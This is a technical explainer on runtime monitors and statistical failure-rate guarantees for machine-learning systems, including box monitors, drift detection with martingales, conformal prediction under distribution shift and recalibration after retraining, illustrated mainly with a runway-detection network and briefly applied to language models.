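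The main advantage of rules about declared conditions is that engineers can read and verify them, which also makes mistakes easy to find. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine their limits by fitting a decision tree to simulated drives, and two of the published rules conflict. In some lighting, one rule permits driving at 60 km/h in dry weather with 2 km of visibility, and the other forbids it. Even correct rules don't cover conditions that nobody listed, such as the snow in the earlier example.

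### The box monitor

Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor that checks whether a network is processing an input in a familiar way:

1. Run the network on labelled images and record the values in one of its internal layers.
2. Group the images with similar values, and enclose each group in a box, which is a range for each value.
3. Mark a box as positive if it represents correct outputs and negative if it represents wrong ones.
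4. In operation, accept an output if its internal values fall in a positive box, and reject it if they fall in a negative one.

They suggest two error bounds. The first applies to each box and limits how often the box's verdict is wrong for inputs inside it. The second applies to the whole monitor and limits how often it is wrong about whether a future input belongs in the confirmed boxes. They leave deriving a single failure-rate bound from the two to future work.

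For accepted inputs, the argument behind the worst-condition claim for haze can also supply the missing step, applied to boxes instead of weather conditions. If the runway developers have 20 positive boxes and show with 99.995% confidence for each box that its failure rate is at most 1%, then the failure rate over all accepted images is at most 1% with 99.9% confidence.

This requires 986 failure-free images in every box, or 19,720 in total, compared with 688 for accepted images as a whole. The developers also need new images for the count, because they fitted the boxes to the old ones. The claim then still holds if the frequency of each box changes. However, it assumes that the distribution of images within each box stays the same, and a hazy image could fall in a corner of a positive box that contained no calibration images.

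### Three monitors on runway images

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tests a box monitor, without error bounds, alongside two simpler checks. One checks the aircraft's position and angles against declared limits. The other checks whether the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges are within the usual ranges. On 2,212 simulated images of unfamiliar runways, the detector made an error in 20.2%. The published results imply these rates:

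| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors among rejected images | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Position and angles | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Box monitor | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors reduced the share of images with an undetected error from 20.2% to 10.5%. But rejecting the same number of images at random would have reduced it to 12.0%. Only the box monitor rejected images with a much higher error rate than average.

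The results were different when the researchers corrupted the images. Under the strongest random noise, the detector made errors in 81.6% of images. The check on image statistics caught all of these errors, while the box monitor caught about 6%. One likely reason is that the box monitor examines only the runways the detector reports, so it has nothing to check when the detector finds none.

### What bounds on autoencoder detectors cover

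Another way to recognise unfamiliar inputs is with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on familiar images often reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) combines this idea with conformal prediction to control the false-alarm rate. The calibration uses only familiar images, so it does not limit how many unfamiliar ones the detector misses.

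Prashant and Easwaran (2023) set out to bound that miss rate in *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*. They trained a variational autoencoder, which also learns a probability distribution for the compressed data, on simulated driving images from one stretch of road in bright, dry weather. Their detector accepts an image if enough calibration images lie near it in the compressed space.

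To bound the miss rate directly, they would need a sample of unfamiliar images, which they consider infeasible to obtain. Instead, they drew 100,000 random points from the autoencoder's own distribution. The detector rejected 4,301 of them, from which they calculated an upper limit of 4.57% at 99.9999% confidence.

Those points represent familiar data, so the limit applies to false alarms rather than misses. A detector that accepted everything would reject none of the points, so the same formula would give it a limit of about 0.03%, even though it would miss every unfamiliar image.

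A later detector has a similar problem. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) uses several autoencoders to learn how a system normally moves from one state to the next. The detector raises an alarm if all of them reconstruct a new transition poorly. The paper claims a guaranteed detection rate, but the detector's threshold comes only from transitions in the training environment, so it can control only false alarms. Even that guarantee is doubtful, because the algorithm collects its calibration transitions one after another from a continuing run, so they depend on each other, like the frames of a single approach.

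### Predicting whether the system will stay safe

How familiar an input is does not reliably indicate safety, since an unfamiliar input can be harmless and a crash can follow a familiar one. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, therefore predict safety directly, using networks that estimate from the most recent camera images the probability that the system will be safe a set number of frames later. They tested the method on a simulated racing car, a simulated pole balanced on a cart, and a small physical car that has to stay in its lane.

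To bound the error in these probabilities, the method sorts held-out predictions into bins of similar size. It repeatedly draws samples from each bin and measures the difference between the average predicted probability and the share of cases that were safe. The conformal rank rule then gives a bound intended to cover 95% of these differences. In tests, the bounds covered 96.1% to 98.5% of the differences and averaged 9.2 percentage points for the racing car, 4.1 for the pole and 6.3 for the physical car.

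The bound applies to a bin's average, not to each prediction. If the average probability of safety in a bin is 90%, half of its situations could be certain to stay safe while the other half have only an 80% chance of it. The bounds are also too wide for strict limits. With an error bound of 9.2 points, even a prediction of 100% supports a claim of only 90.8%.

Mao and colleagues also tested networks that give a yes-or-no answer. For the racing car, the most accurate one classified 18% of unsafe situations as safe when predicting 60 frames ahead, and 36% when predicting 180 frames ahead.

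A learned monitor can also fail under the same conditions as the network it checks. The racing-car monitor's image classifier labelled 0.4% of unsafe images as safe under normal conditions, but 52.8% when forecasting errors had distorted the images. Mao and colleagues reduced the second figure to 7.1% by slightly adjusting the classifier for each image so that its answers for altered copies of that image agreed more closely.

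### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A proof of safety usually depends on several assumptions, each of which may need its own monitor. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The proof assumes that the vehicle started in a state the proof covers, moves as its model predicts, and locates the pipeline to within a stated error.

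The other requirements depend on what the vehicle detects. If it detects no obstacle, there must be none. If it detects one, the obstacle must be real and the measured distance accurate. (These conditions follow the paper's text. Its printed formula swaps the ones for missed and false obstacles.) Ruchkin and colleagues write these requirements as a logical formula, estimate the probability that each assumption holds, and combine the estimates according to the formula.

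Suppose the vehicle detects no obstacle, and each of the four relevant assumptions holds with probability 95%. If they are independent, all four hold with probability 0.95⁴, or 81.5%. If they are dependent, the probability could be from 80% to 95%. The union bound gives the lower figure, so using it instead of assuming independence lowers the estimate by only about 1.5 percentage points.

Dependence between two assumptions matters much more when only one of them needs to hold for safety. Two assumptions that each fail 5% of the time will fail together 0.25% of the time if they are independent, but up to 5% if their failures have the same cause. Ruchkin and colleagues give the example of murky water, which can make the obstacle detector miss real obstacles, report false ones and misjudge distances. They suggest modelling all the assumptions about one component together.

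A follow-up, *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin et al., 2021), proved bounds on the error of the combined probability when the estimates are multiplied or combined in a weighted average. It still treated the assumptions as conditionally independent. A low combined probability doesn't mean that an accident is likely, because a system may stay safe even when an assumption fails.

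### The risk that remains

Suppose 1% of inputs fall outside the operating environment, the monitor misses 5% of those, and half of the missed ones cause a failure. They add

1% × 5% × 50% = 0.025%

to the failure rate per input, or one failure in 4,000 inputs. The runway developers could afford this with a limit of 1%, but it is 250,000 times a limit of 10⁻⁹.

The 5% is the hardest of these figures to justify. To estimate it, developers would need a representative sample of the conditions they failed to anticipate, which they can't collect. They can test the monitor on fog, noise or blur, but the result depends on which conditions they choose. In the runway experiment, the check on image statistics missed none of the detector's errors under random noise but 85% of them under a medium level of frosted blur. An average of such figures is little help in predicting how many errors the monitor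 will miss in the next unexpected condition.

A cautious assessor could assume the monitor prevents no failures and count the full 1% as failures, just as they would count inputs outside a proved region. Developers could then lower the added risk only by making such inputs rarer. Some methods avoid the problem by assuming a limit on how much conditions can change, but someone has to justify that limit.

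### Slow drift

A monitor that checks one input at a time may not detect a gradual change in the mix of inputs. If the share of hazy images slowly rises from 10% to 20%, the runway network's failure rate exceeds its 1% limit, even though each hazy image is within the permitted conditions.

A test martingale detects such changes by accumulating evidence through imaginary bets that conditions have changed. Suppose the developers measure how blurred each image is and compare it with all earlier images. If the images are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to fall in the blurrier half or the sharper half. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.4 after each image in the blurrier half and by 0.6 after each image in the sharper half. Without drift, the average factor is 1, so the stake does not grow on average.

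By Ville's inequality, if there is no drift, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the monitor runs. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) gives the example of raising an alarm when the stake reaches 100, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. An ordinary test at the 1% level, repeated daily on new data, would almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually.

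If drift puts 70% of new images in the blurrier half from the start, the stake typically reaches 100 after about 56 images. If 1,000 normal images come first, the stake shrinks to about 10⁻³⁸ before the drift begins, and it then needs about 1,100 more images to reach 100 and raise the alarm. Actual delays would be slightly longer, because the blurred images gradually become part of the history that the monitor uses for comparison.

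Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) proved in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that the standard method's delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. They solved this by starting a new bet at every input and giving the bets weights that add up to at most 1. With a weight of 1/(k(k+1)) for the bet that starts at image k, the alarm in the example would take about 220 images instead of 1,100. In general, their method's delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. In one simulation, their method raised the alarm about 350 times faster than the standard method when the change came at the latest time they tested.

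*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a martingale to check a proof of safety during operation. The proof, called a barrier certificate, gives every state a danger value, which is at least 1 in unsafe states and must not rise on average as the system runs. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most the starting danger value. The martingale grows when the danger value rises, so a certificate that no longer fits the system eventually triggers an alarm.

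In a test on a robot controller, combining the monitor with a preset intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs, and the checks took 0.43 milliseconds per step. The false-alarm limit applies to each run separately, so with a limit of 5%, the monitor could still raise about 50 false alarms in 1,000 runs when the certificate is valid.

An alarm from a martingale shows that the measured quantity has changed, but the change may not affect the failure rate. If the developers track only the images, they could also miss a camera that has slipped slightly out of alignment, because the images would look normal even though every reported position would be wrong. Detecting this requires the true positions, which may arrive late. If they arrive after 30 days and the system flies 100 approaches a day, it completes 3,000 approaches before the developers have any evidence of the problem.

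### Adaptive conformal inference

Instead of raising an alarm, a system can adjust its error bounds as it runs. In adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021, the system keeps a working miss rate and updates it after every output:

new working rate = old working rate + γ × (target miss rate − m)

Here m is 1 if the true value was outside the bound and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of each adjustment. A miss lowers the working rate, which widens the next bound, and a success raises the rate slightly.

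The long-run miss rate stays close to the target however the data change. Over T outputs, the updates add up to γT times the difference between the target and the actual miss rate. The working rate can have a net change of only about 1, because the bound becomes infinite when the rate falls below 0 and empty when it rises above 1. The difference is therefore at most about 1/(γT). With γ = 0.005, this limit is 2 percentage points after 10,000 outputs, but 20 points after 1,000.

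This guarantee does not limit the miss rate at any particular moment. Cao and colleagues similarly object that such methods give only average or long-run guarantees. Suppose the target is 5%, the working rate is also 5%, and sudden snow makes every position error larger than any in the calibration set. Each miss lowers the working rate by 0.475 points, so the system misses 11 times in a row before its bound becomes infinite. 209 successes in clear weather can then bring the average miss rate back to 5%, but by then the aircraft may have left the runway. The method also needs the true value after each output. If the true positions arrive only after landing, the bound can't adapt during the approach.

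### Alarm delay and handover

A correct alarm is useful only if the fallback can still prevent an accident. An aircraft flying at 70 m/s covers the last 3 nautical miles in about 79 seconds. If the system processes 60 images in that time and needs ten of them to raise an alarm, the aircraft travels more than 900 m before the alarm. Engineers have to show that the fallback is safe from every state the system could have reached when the alarm is raised, for instance by calculating reachable sets that account for the delay. The fallback for a parking car is usually to brake to a stop, but an aircraft has to climb away or have the crew complete the landing.

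Frequent false alarms also add risk. Like the network's own errors, they accumulate over an approach, so independent false alarms on 1% of images would affect 45% of approaches. If the crew mishandles one sudden handover in 1,000, those false alarms would cause failures in 0.045% of approaches. The developers could require several alarms in a row before a handover, but this would lengthen the delay.

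The fallback's failure rate has to be estimated under the conditions in which handovers happen. Crews may land safely on nearly every clear day, but if fog causes the handover, they have the same poor view as the camera. Ruchkin and colleagues list the choice of response as an open problem, and point out that the system must also identify what went wrong. Switching to a second camera would help if the first had failed, but not if fog obscured the view of both.

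## How far the guarantee holds outside its environment

After a change in conditions, developers can still limit the failure rate if they can limit the size of the change. If the failure rate was at most ε in the old environment, then in the new one

failure rate ≤ ε + d

where d is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of accepted inputs and their correct labels. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Failure is one such event, so its probability can rise by at most d. Developers can also use the limit

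failure rate ≤ B × ε

if no case becomes more than B times as likely. The failure rate is the total probability of all the cases that fail, so it can't grow by a larger factor than those cases do.

| Limit in the old environment | New limit if d = 0.05 | New limit if d = 0.001 | New limit if B = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 1.1% | 3% |
| One in a million | About 5% | About 0.1% | Three in a million |

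A distance of 0.001 can mean that one accepted image in 1,000 shows something that never occurred before. That raises a 1% limit by a tenth and a one-in-a-million limit about a thousandfold. Near-deterministic claims therefore weaken the most, in relative terms, when developers know only d. The ratio limit multiplies every claim by the same factor, but it requires that no case, however rare, become more than B times as likely.

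Developers can't tighten either limit without knowing more about the change, because it might add only cases that fail. If the old limit held at 99.9% confidence, so does the new one, provided that d or B is correct.

That value has to be the distance among accepted images. If the system accepted 60% of all images in the old environment, a distance of 0.05 among all images can be as much as 0.05/0.6, or about 0.083, among accepted ones.

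### Four kinds of change

How much of a guarantee developers can keep depends on what has changed:

| Change | Runway example | What developers can keep |
|---|---|---|
| The same inputs occur with new frequencies | Haze becomes more common | A recalculated limit, if they know the new frequencies |
| The same input has a different correct label | The camera slips in its mount | Nothing specific until they collect new labels |
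| Wholly new conditions appear | Snow covers the runway | A limit that counts every new case as a failure |
| An adversary chooses the inputs | Someone paints a false runway | Proofs that cover every input the adversary can produce |

Covariate shift is a change in how often different inputs occur, and concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels (Paoletti, 2025, *Conformal prediction for reliable AI*, lecture at Oxford). With concept drift, the images may look exactly as before, so no correction based on the images alone can restore the guarantee.

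No finite B covers wholly new conditions, because their old probability was zero. Developers can instead combine the two limits. If no old condition becomes more than B times as likely, and new conditions make up a share q of accepted images, the failure rate is at most Bε + q. For example, if ε is 1%, haze becomes three times as likely, no other old condition increases by more than that, and snow is new and appears in 0.5% of accepted images, the failure rate is at most 3.5%.

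A low failure rate may offer no protection against an adversary. If the runway network fails on one image in a million, an attacker who can find such an image and show it on every approach raises the failure rate to 100%. Developers can still rely on a deterministic guarantee that covers every input in a stated set, provided the attacker can't produce inputs outside that set.

Paoletti describes a way to make conformal prediction sets robust to small alterations of an image. A neural network verifier calculates how low each label's error score could be if someone had altered the image by up to a stated amount. In one example, three labels have scores of 0.86, 0.91 and 0.28, and the conformal bound is 0.75, so the ordinary set contains only the third label. The verifier finds that the scores could be as low as 0.23, 0.79 and 0.12, so the robust set contains the first and third labels. Its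 coverage is still an average over the original images, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who can also choose which image to alter.

Many systems face both random conditions and deliberate behaviour. He and colleagues suggest treating variables that the system hardly affects, such as weather, as random. For people's reactions to the system, they would assume the worst behaviour consistent with laws, regulations and domain knowledge.

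### Reweighting for new frequencies

Suppose the runway system moves to an airport where 30% of accepted images show haze, instead of 10%. The 8 m bound from the earlier example misses 2% of clear images and 32% of hazy ones, so its miss rate rises from 5% to 11%. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this by weighting the calibration data:

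1. Give each calibration image a weight equal to its probability in the new environment divided by its probability in the old one. Here that is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, for clear images and 0.3/0.1, or 3, for hazy ones.
2. Give the new image its own weight in the same way, and treat its unknown error as infinite.
3. Sort the errors and add up the weights from the smallest error upwards. The bound is the error at which the sum reaches 95% of the total.

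If all the weights are 1, this is ordinary conformal prediction. With the haze weights and 1,000 calibration images, 900 of them clear, the total weight for a hazy new image is 1,003. Errors above the bound can have a combined weight of about 50, including 3 for the new image. If no clear image has an error above the bound, 15 of the 100 hazy calibration images can. The bound restores 95% coverage on average, but in this case it still misses about 15% of hazy images.

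Weighting makes the result depend more on a few images. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

which is about 692 here, so the bound varies between calibration sets about as much as one from 692 unweighted images. If haze rose to 90% of accepted images, the effective sample size would be only 123.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They created a shift by resampling the test data and repeated the experiment with 5,000 random splits. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction had 90.2% coverage before the shift and 82.2% after it. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8%. The weighted coverage varied more between splits than coverage had before the shift, but the increase was about what would be expected from the smaller effective sample size.

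That result used the true weights. Developers can estimate them by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input probability p of being new, the input's weight is proportional to p/(1−p). This worked well for the wing sections, with 91.0% coverage, but that data had only five input variables. Even then, one type of classifier sometimes gave an input a probability of 1 of being new, which made the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues had to cap its probabilities.

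A classifier could probably tell two airports apart from almost any image, so this method would give useless weights for the runway network. Developers can avoid this problem if they know that only a few measured conditions have changed. If haze looks the same at both airports, the haze weights need only two frequencies, which weather records can provide. A similar method handles changes in how often each label occurs, such as when a disease becomes more common but looks the same in scans. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit that method to Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021).

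Weighting can't extend a guarantee to snow if no calibration image shows snow. *KMM-CP* (2026), a paper on estimating the weights, states the formal condition that any set of inputs with zero probability in the calibration distribution must also have zero probability in the new one.

Like ordinary conformal prediction, the weighted version has the right coverage only on average over calibration sets. If the weights are known and never exceed B, developers can get a two-part guarantee by discarding images at random, keeping each one with probability w/B, where w is its weight. Here they would keep every hazy image and about 26% of the clear ones, leaving about 3,300 of 10,000 images. The remaining images are a random sample from the new distribution, so the exact binomial bound applies.

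### One bound for every shift up to a stated size

Developers who don't know how conditions will change can choose a bound that holds for every change up to a stated size. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, do this with a family of measures called f-divergences. A common one takes the ratio between each case's new and old probability, subtracts 1, squares the result and averages it over the old distribution. Half of that average is ρ, and

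failure rate ≤ ε + √(2ρε(1−ε))

The paper gives the matching formula for a divergence without the factor of one half, but the formula is correct only if the divergence includes that factor. With ρ = 0.01, a 1% limit becomes 2.4%, and a one-in-a-million limit becomes about 140 in a million.

To allow for such a shift, developers set the conformal bound at a larger calibration error. With 1,000 calibration images, a 95% target and ρ = 0.01, they would use the 974th smallest error instead of the 951st.

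Knowing more about the change gives a tighter limit. In the original haze example, the network fails on 0.78% of accepted images when 10% of them show haze. If that share rises to 30%, the different measures give these results:

| What developers know | Value | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | d = 0.2 | 20.8% |
| Divergence | ρ = 0.22 | 6.6% |
| Largest ratio | B = 3 | 2.3% |
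| New share of haze and failure rate in each condition | 30%; 0.2% and 6% | 1.9% |

Choosing ρ is the difficult part. Cauchois and colleagues search the calibration data for large groups of similar inputs with unusually poor coverage, and choose ρ so that the bound would cover those groups too. They call this "well-motivated, but still heuristic", because future conditions may differ from the existing data more than any two parts of that data differ from each other.

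### Gradual drift

If conditions drift steadily, each calibration image comes from a slightly different distribution. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) show in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that, if the images are independent, this drift lowers the coverage of conformal prediction by at most twice the average distance between each calibration image's distribution and the new image's distribution. The average includes a distance of zero for the new image itself.

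For a single jump between two environments, this limit is looser than necessary: it allows a coverage loss of up to 2d, while the additive limit allows at most d. For gradual drift, developers can use it to work out how to reduce the loss by giving older images less weight. Suppose the distribution moves by 0.0001 with each approach, so that the image from 500 approaches ago is at a distance of 0.05. With 1,000 equally weighted images, coverage could fall by up to 10 percentage points. If each image instead has 99% of the weight of the next newer one, the loss is at most 2 points, but the effective sample size drops to about 200.

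Developers have to fix these weights before seeing the data. Unlike the frequency weights of Tibshirani and colleagues, these weights don't require knowing how conditions have changed, and they don't reduce average coverage if nothing has changed.

### Why no one can certify the size of a shift in advance

All of these limits require a value for the size of the shift, and data from the old environment can't provide one. The network might work exactly as before at one new airport and fail on every image at another. Until someone collects data at the new airport, the developers have the same records in both cases, so they can't use those records to calculate which case they face.

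Unlabelled images from the new airport could show how common haze is, but not that the camera has slipped. Without further assumptions, they also can't put an upper limit on d. Suppose the new environment produces images only from a fixed list of a trillion images drawn at random from the old distribution. The old environment has practically no chance of producing any image on the list, so d is 1, its largest possible value. Yet 10,000 images from the list would almost certainly contain no repeats and would be indistinguishable from 10,000 images of the old environment.

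In that example the failure rate would hardly change, even though d is as large as possible. A repainted hangar could also make every image distinguishable from the old ones without affecting the network's errors. Barber and colleagues point out that coverage is affected only by a change in the distribution of errors, which may be much smaller than d. But developers need labels to measure errors, and once they have a random sample of labelled images from the new environment, they can bound the network's failure rate there directly, without d.

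Drift of the same size can raise or lower coverage, and the direction is also unknown in advance. Barber and colleagues give the example of data that become more or less variable over time. Coverage falls if the data become more variable, because the old intervals are then too narrow, and rises if the data become less variable.

The shift inequalities are therefore most useful when something other than the network's own test data limits the change. For example, if long weather records show that haze never affects more than 30% of approaches, and the system accepts hazy and clear images equally often, developers can justify B = 3. They must still assume that the haze looks the same as before.

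For near-deterministic claims, even a small error in such an assumption is too large. To keep a one-in-a-million limit below two in a million with the additive inequality, developers would have to show that d is at most one in a million. If new conditions such as snow are the only change, developers would need about 6.9 million images, none showing a new condition, to show this at 99.9% confidence, which is as many as they would need to test the failure rate directly.

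### Measured losses of coverage

Coverage can drop substantially even when researchers carefully try to reproduce the original conditions. Researchers made new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. Cauchois and colleagues calibrated on the original data and measured coverage on the new images. Coverage was 88% instead of 95% on CIFAR-10, and 80% instead of 90% on ImageNet. The additive inequality implies that the distance between the old and new distributions was at least roughly 0.07 for CIFAR-10 and 0.10 for ImageNet.

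Coverage fell much further in recent experiments with larger changes. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, the study of kidney-disease models mentioned earlier, one model's coverage fell from 96.7% on the original patients to 20.6% on patients from another source, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing at random between the two possible diagnoses.

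Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, compared eight supply-chain tasks, such as predicting an order's payment terms or shipping conditions. The models learned from data from before February 2020, and Lee calibrated them on data from February to July 2020, with a coverage target of 90%. On data from after July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, coverage fell by more than 70 percentage points on three tasks, by between 8.5 and 18.5 points on four, and by only 0.1 points on one.

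Standard tests for distribution shift detected a shift in all eight tasks, but the strength of the signal was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage. The model's reliance on a single input variable predicted the loss better. Among the tasks where one variable accounted for more than 40% of the model's total reliance on its inputs, three lost over 70 points of coverage, one lost 18.5 and one lost 0.1. Lee measured this correlation on models built from sequences of decision trees. It was much weaker for neural networks, so it would be a poor guide for the runway system.

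Mixtures of familiar conditions are easier to handle. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested classifiers on changing mixtures of 26 kinds of data. Ordinary conformal prediction missed its target for some mixtures. A bound based on the worst kind of data met the target for every mixture, but its coverage was far above the target, so its prediction sets were larger than necessary. The paper's adaptive methods also met the target for every mixture, and their coverage varied much less than ordinary conformal prediction's.

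*C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, tests a version of the additive inequality. It calibrates a model on school mathematics problems to a coverage target of 88%, then tests it on other subjects, including graduate-level science. Coverage stayed above the theoretical minimum even under severe shift, but this is weak evidence of good performance because the minimum is very low when the shift is severe.

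### Testing whether a new environment fits a verified model

A safety proof for a whole system may carry over if the new environment fits the model behind the proof. Peper and colleagues propose a test of this for their interval model, which gives a range for the probability of each perception error in each state:

1. Run the system in the new environment, and record its true and estimated states.
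2. For each state, start by treating all possible sets of error probabilities as equally likely, then update this distribution with the new counts.
3. Draw many sets of error probabilities from the updated distribution, and calculate the share that fall within the model's ranges.
4. Combine the shares for all states into a single confidence that the environment fits the model.

If the new environment falls within the ranges the guarantee covers, the original limit on the probability of failure still applies. Wider ranges are more likely to include a new environment, but they also make the worst case worse, so developers have to accept a weaker limit.

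Peper and colleagues tried the test on a simulated agent that moves towards a target whose position it can only estimate. Their model guaranteed success in at least 58.4% of runs. For four sets of runs in the original environment, the confidence that the model fit was between 65% and 78%. It was zero in all ten environments where they added a constant error of 2.45 to 3 units to the estimates.

These environments were easy to tell apart. The agent succeeded in every run in the original environment, but in at most 50.5% of runs in the altered ones. Peper and colleagues left out environments with errors between 0 and 2.45 units because they could not establish whether those environments fitted the model. Developers would most need the test in such borderline cases.

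The reported confidence is also weaker than it looks. It is the median over all the states, so it could be much lower for up to half of them. The safety limit carries over only if every state fits at once, and the probability of that can be lower than the probability that the worst state fits. To be 99.9% confident by the union bound that all 576 states in the agent's model fit, developers would need about 99.9998% confidence in each.

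As with reachable sets, counting failures supports a stronger claim than the model does from the same data. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the success rate is at least 99.3% at 99.9% confidence, compared with the model's lower bound of 58.4%. However, the model can also cover other starting states and safety requirements.

### Recalibrating and carrying over old evidence

The most reliable way to extend a guarantee is to repeat the calibration in the new environment. The runway developers' 1% limit requires 688 accepted images with no failures. If the system accepts 60% of images, collecting them takes about 1,150 approaches, or 12 days at an airport with 100 suitable approaches a day. A one-in-a-million limit would take about 315 years at the same rate. The developers can still use the old images to choose a confidence threshold, then test it once on the new images.

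Conservative Bayesian inference, described earlier, lets assessors give old results some weight as well. Suppose they are 90% confident, from tests at the old airport and a comparison of the two sites, that the network's failure rate at the new one is at most 0.1%. They then need this many accepted images without a failure at the new airport to support a 1% limit:

| Confidence required | With the 90% prior confidence | By the zero-failure rule |
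|---|---|---|
| 95% | 83 | 299 |
| 99% | 265 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 521 | 688 |

The saving shrinks as the required confidence rises, because the assessors' remaining 10% of doubt matters more.

That doubt also limits how much evidence from the old airport can help. Even if a million more approaches there made the assessors certain of its failure rate, they would still have to judge whether the new airport is equally easy. If they are only 90% confident that it is, they can't justify starting with more than 90% confidence in the new claim, unless they have other evidence about the new airport. To become more confident, they have to study the differences between the airports or collect data at the new one.

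### Widening the environment in stages

He and colleagues recommend proving a limit on a system's risk, improving the system, and then proving a lower limit. Developers could use a similar cycle to widen the operating environment while keeping the limit fixed.

Suppose the runway network's failure rate has a proven limit of 0.5% in dry weather, and its developers want to add rain without exceeding 1% overall. Even if the network failed on every rainy image, the overall failure rate would stay within 1% as long as rain appeared in no more than about 0.5% of accepted images. At 100 accepted approaches a day, that allows only one rainy approach every two days, so collecting 688 would take almost four years.

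Developers can test the network in rain faster by letting it process images while the crew ignores its output. If 20 approaches a day are rainy and the network would have accepted all of them, collecting 688 approaches takes about five weeks. If the network fails on none of these images, the developers can add rain to the operating environment and move on to the next condition. Pilots still flew these approaches, so the developers also have to check how the complete system behaves in rain.

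They also need to divide δ among the stages. With ten stages, each takes 917 images without a failure instead of 688.

Developers who widen the environment in small steps without new tests can lose the guarantee. If each of five changes makes some cases up to 1.5 times as likely, together they can make some cases up to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times as likely, which raises a 1% limit to about 7.6%.

### What retraining does to old evidence

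A network's test results no longer apply once it is retrained, even if the environment stays the same. The developers can count the new version's failures on the old calibration images, unless they used those images to make the changes. They also have to set the confidence threshold again, because the same score may now correspond to a different failure rate.

For a small update, they can reuse the old result by measuring how often the two versions disagree:

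new version's failure rate ≤ old version's failure rate + disagreement rate

A limit on the old version's failure rate can be extended to the new version because the new version can fail on an image the old one got right only if their outputs differ. Developers can measure how often the outputs differ without labels. If the two versions agree on all of 6,905 randomly chosen accepted images, they disagree on at most 0.1% of accepted images, at 99.9% confidence. If the old version's limit was 1%, also at 99.9% confidence, the new version's limit is 1.1%, at 99.8% confidence.

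When the outputs are positions, the developers have to count two outputs as agreeing only if they are within a small distance of each other, and the old version must have met its error tolerance with at least that distance to spare. The developers also have to count an image as a disagreement if only the new version accepts it, and check that the new version accepts at least as large a share of images as the old one.

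The method is of little use after a major retraining, because every corrected error also counts as a disagreement. If the new version corrects errors on 2% of images and makes no new ones, the inequality still raises the limit by 2 percentage points. The developers then need a fresh test of the new version.

Retraining on recent data may not restore the guarantee. In Lee's supply-chain experiment, retraining recovered about 19 percentage points of lost coverage, but this result came from a single training run and was not statistically significant after Lee corrected for multiple comparisons.

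## Applying the procedure to language models and agents

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. An agent is a language model that also acts through tools, such as a web browser or a database. Researchers began applying conformal methods to language models in 2023. *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, by Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, reviews 106 such studies. On average, methods that used only a model's answers came closer to their coverage targets than methods that used its internal probabilities. Developers can therefore calibrate a commercial model even if its owner hides those probabilities.

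The exact binomial bound can be used for generated text as well as for estimates of runway position, but its conditions are harder to meet for text. People can ask a general chatbot anything, so developers can't describe its operating environment with a short list such as haze, distance and roll. A confidence score that works for one subject may also fail for another. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tested semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question several times. With one small model, the target and actual error rates differed by an average of 4 percentage points on trivia questions and 33 on medical questions.

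Users also adapt. If they notice that a system answers short questions and refuses long ones, they may split up their long questions, so the accepted questions become harder than those in the calibration set. Follow-up questions depend on earlier answers, so conversations recorded with one model may not represent conversations with its successor. The shift inequalities help only if developers can limit the size of such changes.

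### A narrow task with a fixed source of requests

The whole procedure still works for some narrow tasks. Suppose a maintenance office receives inspection reports on a standard form, and a language model copies the defect from each report into a database. The operating environment is the set of reports that this office receives on this form. A failure is an entry that differs from the one a qualified engineer would make. The inspectors never see the model's output, so they have little reason to change how they write.

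The developers fix the model version and its instructions, and use separate data to choose a confidence threshold. Engineers then label 2,000 randomly chosen reports. The system accepts 1,200 of them and gets one wrong. At 99.95% confidence for each limit, the error rate among accepted reports is at most 0.83%, and the system accepts at least about 56% of reports. Both limits hold together at 99.9% confidence.

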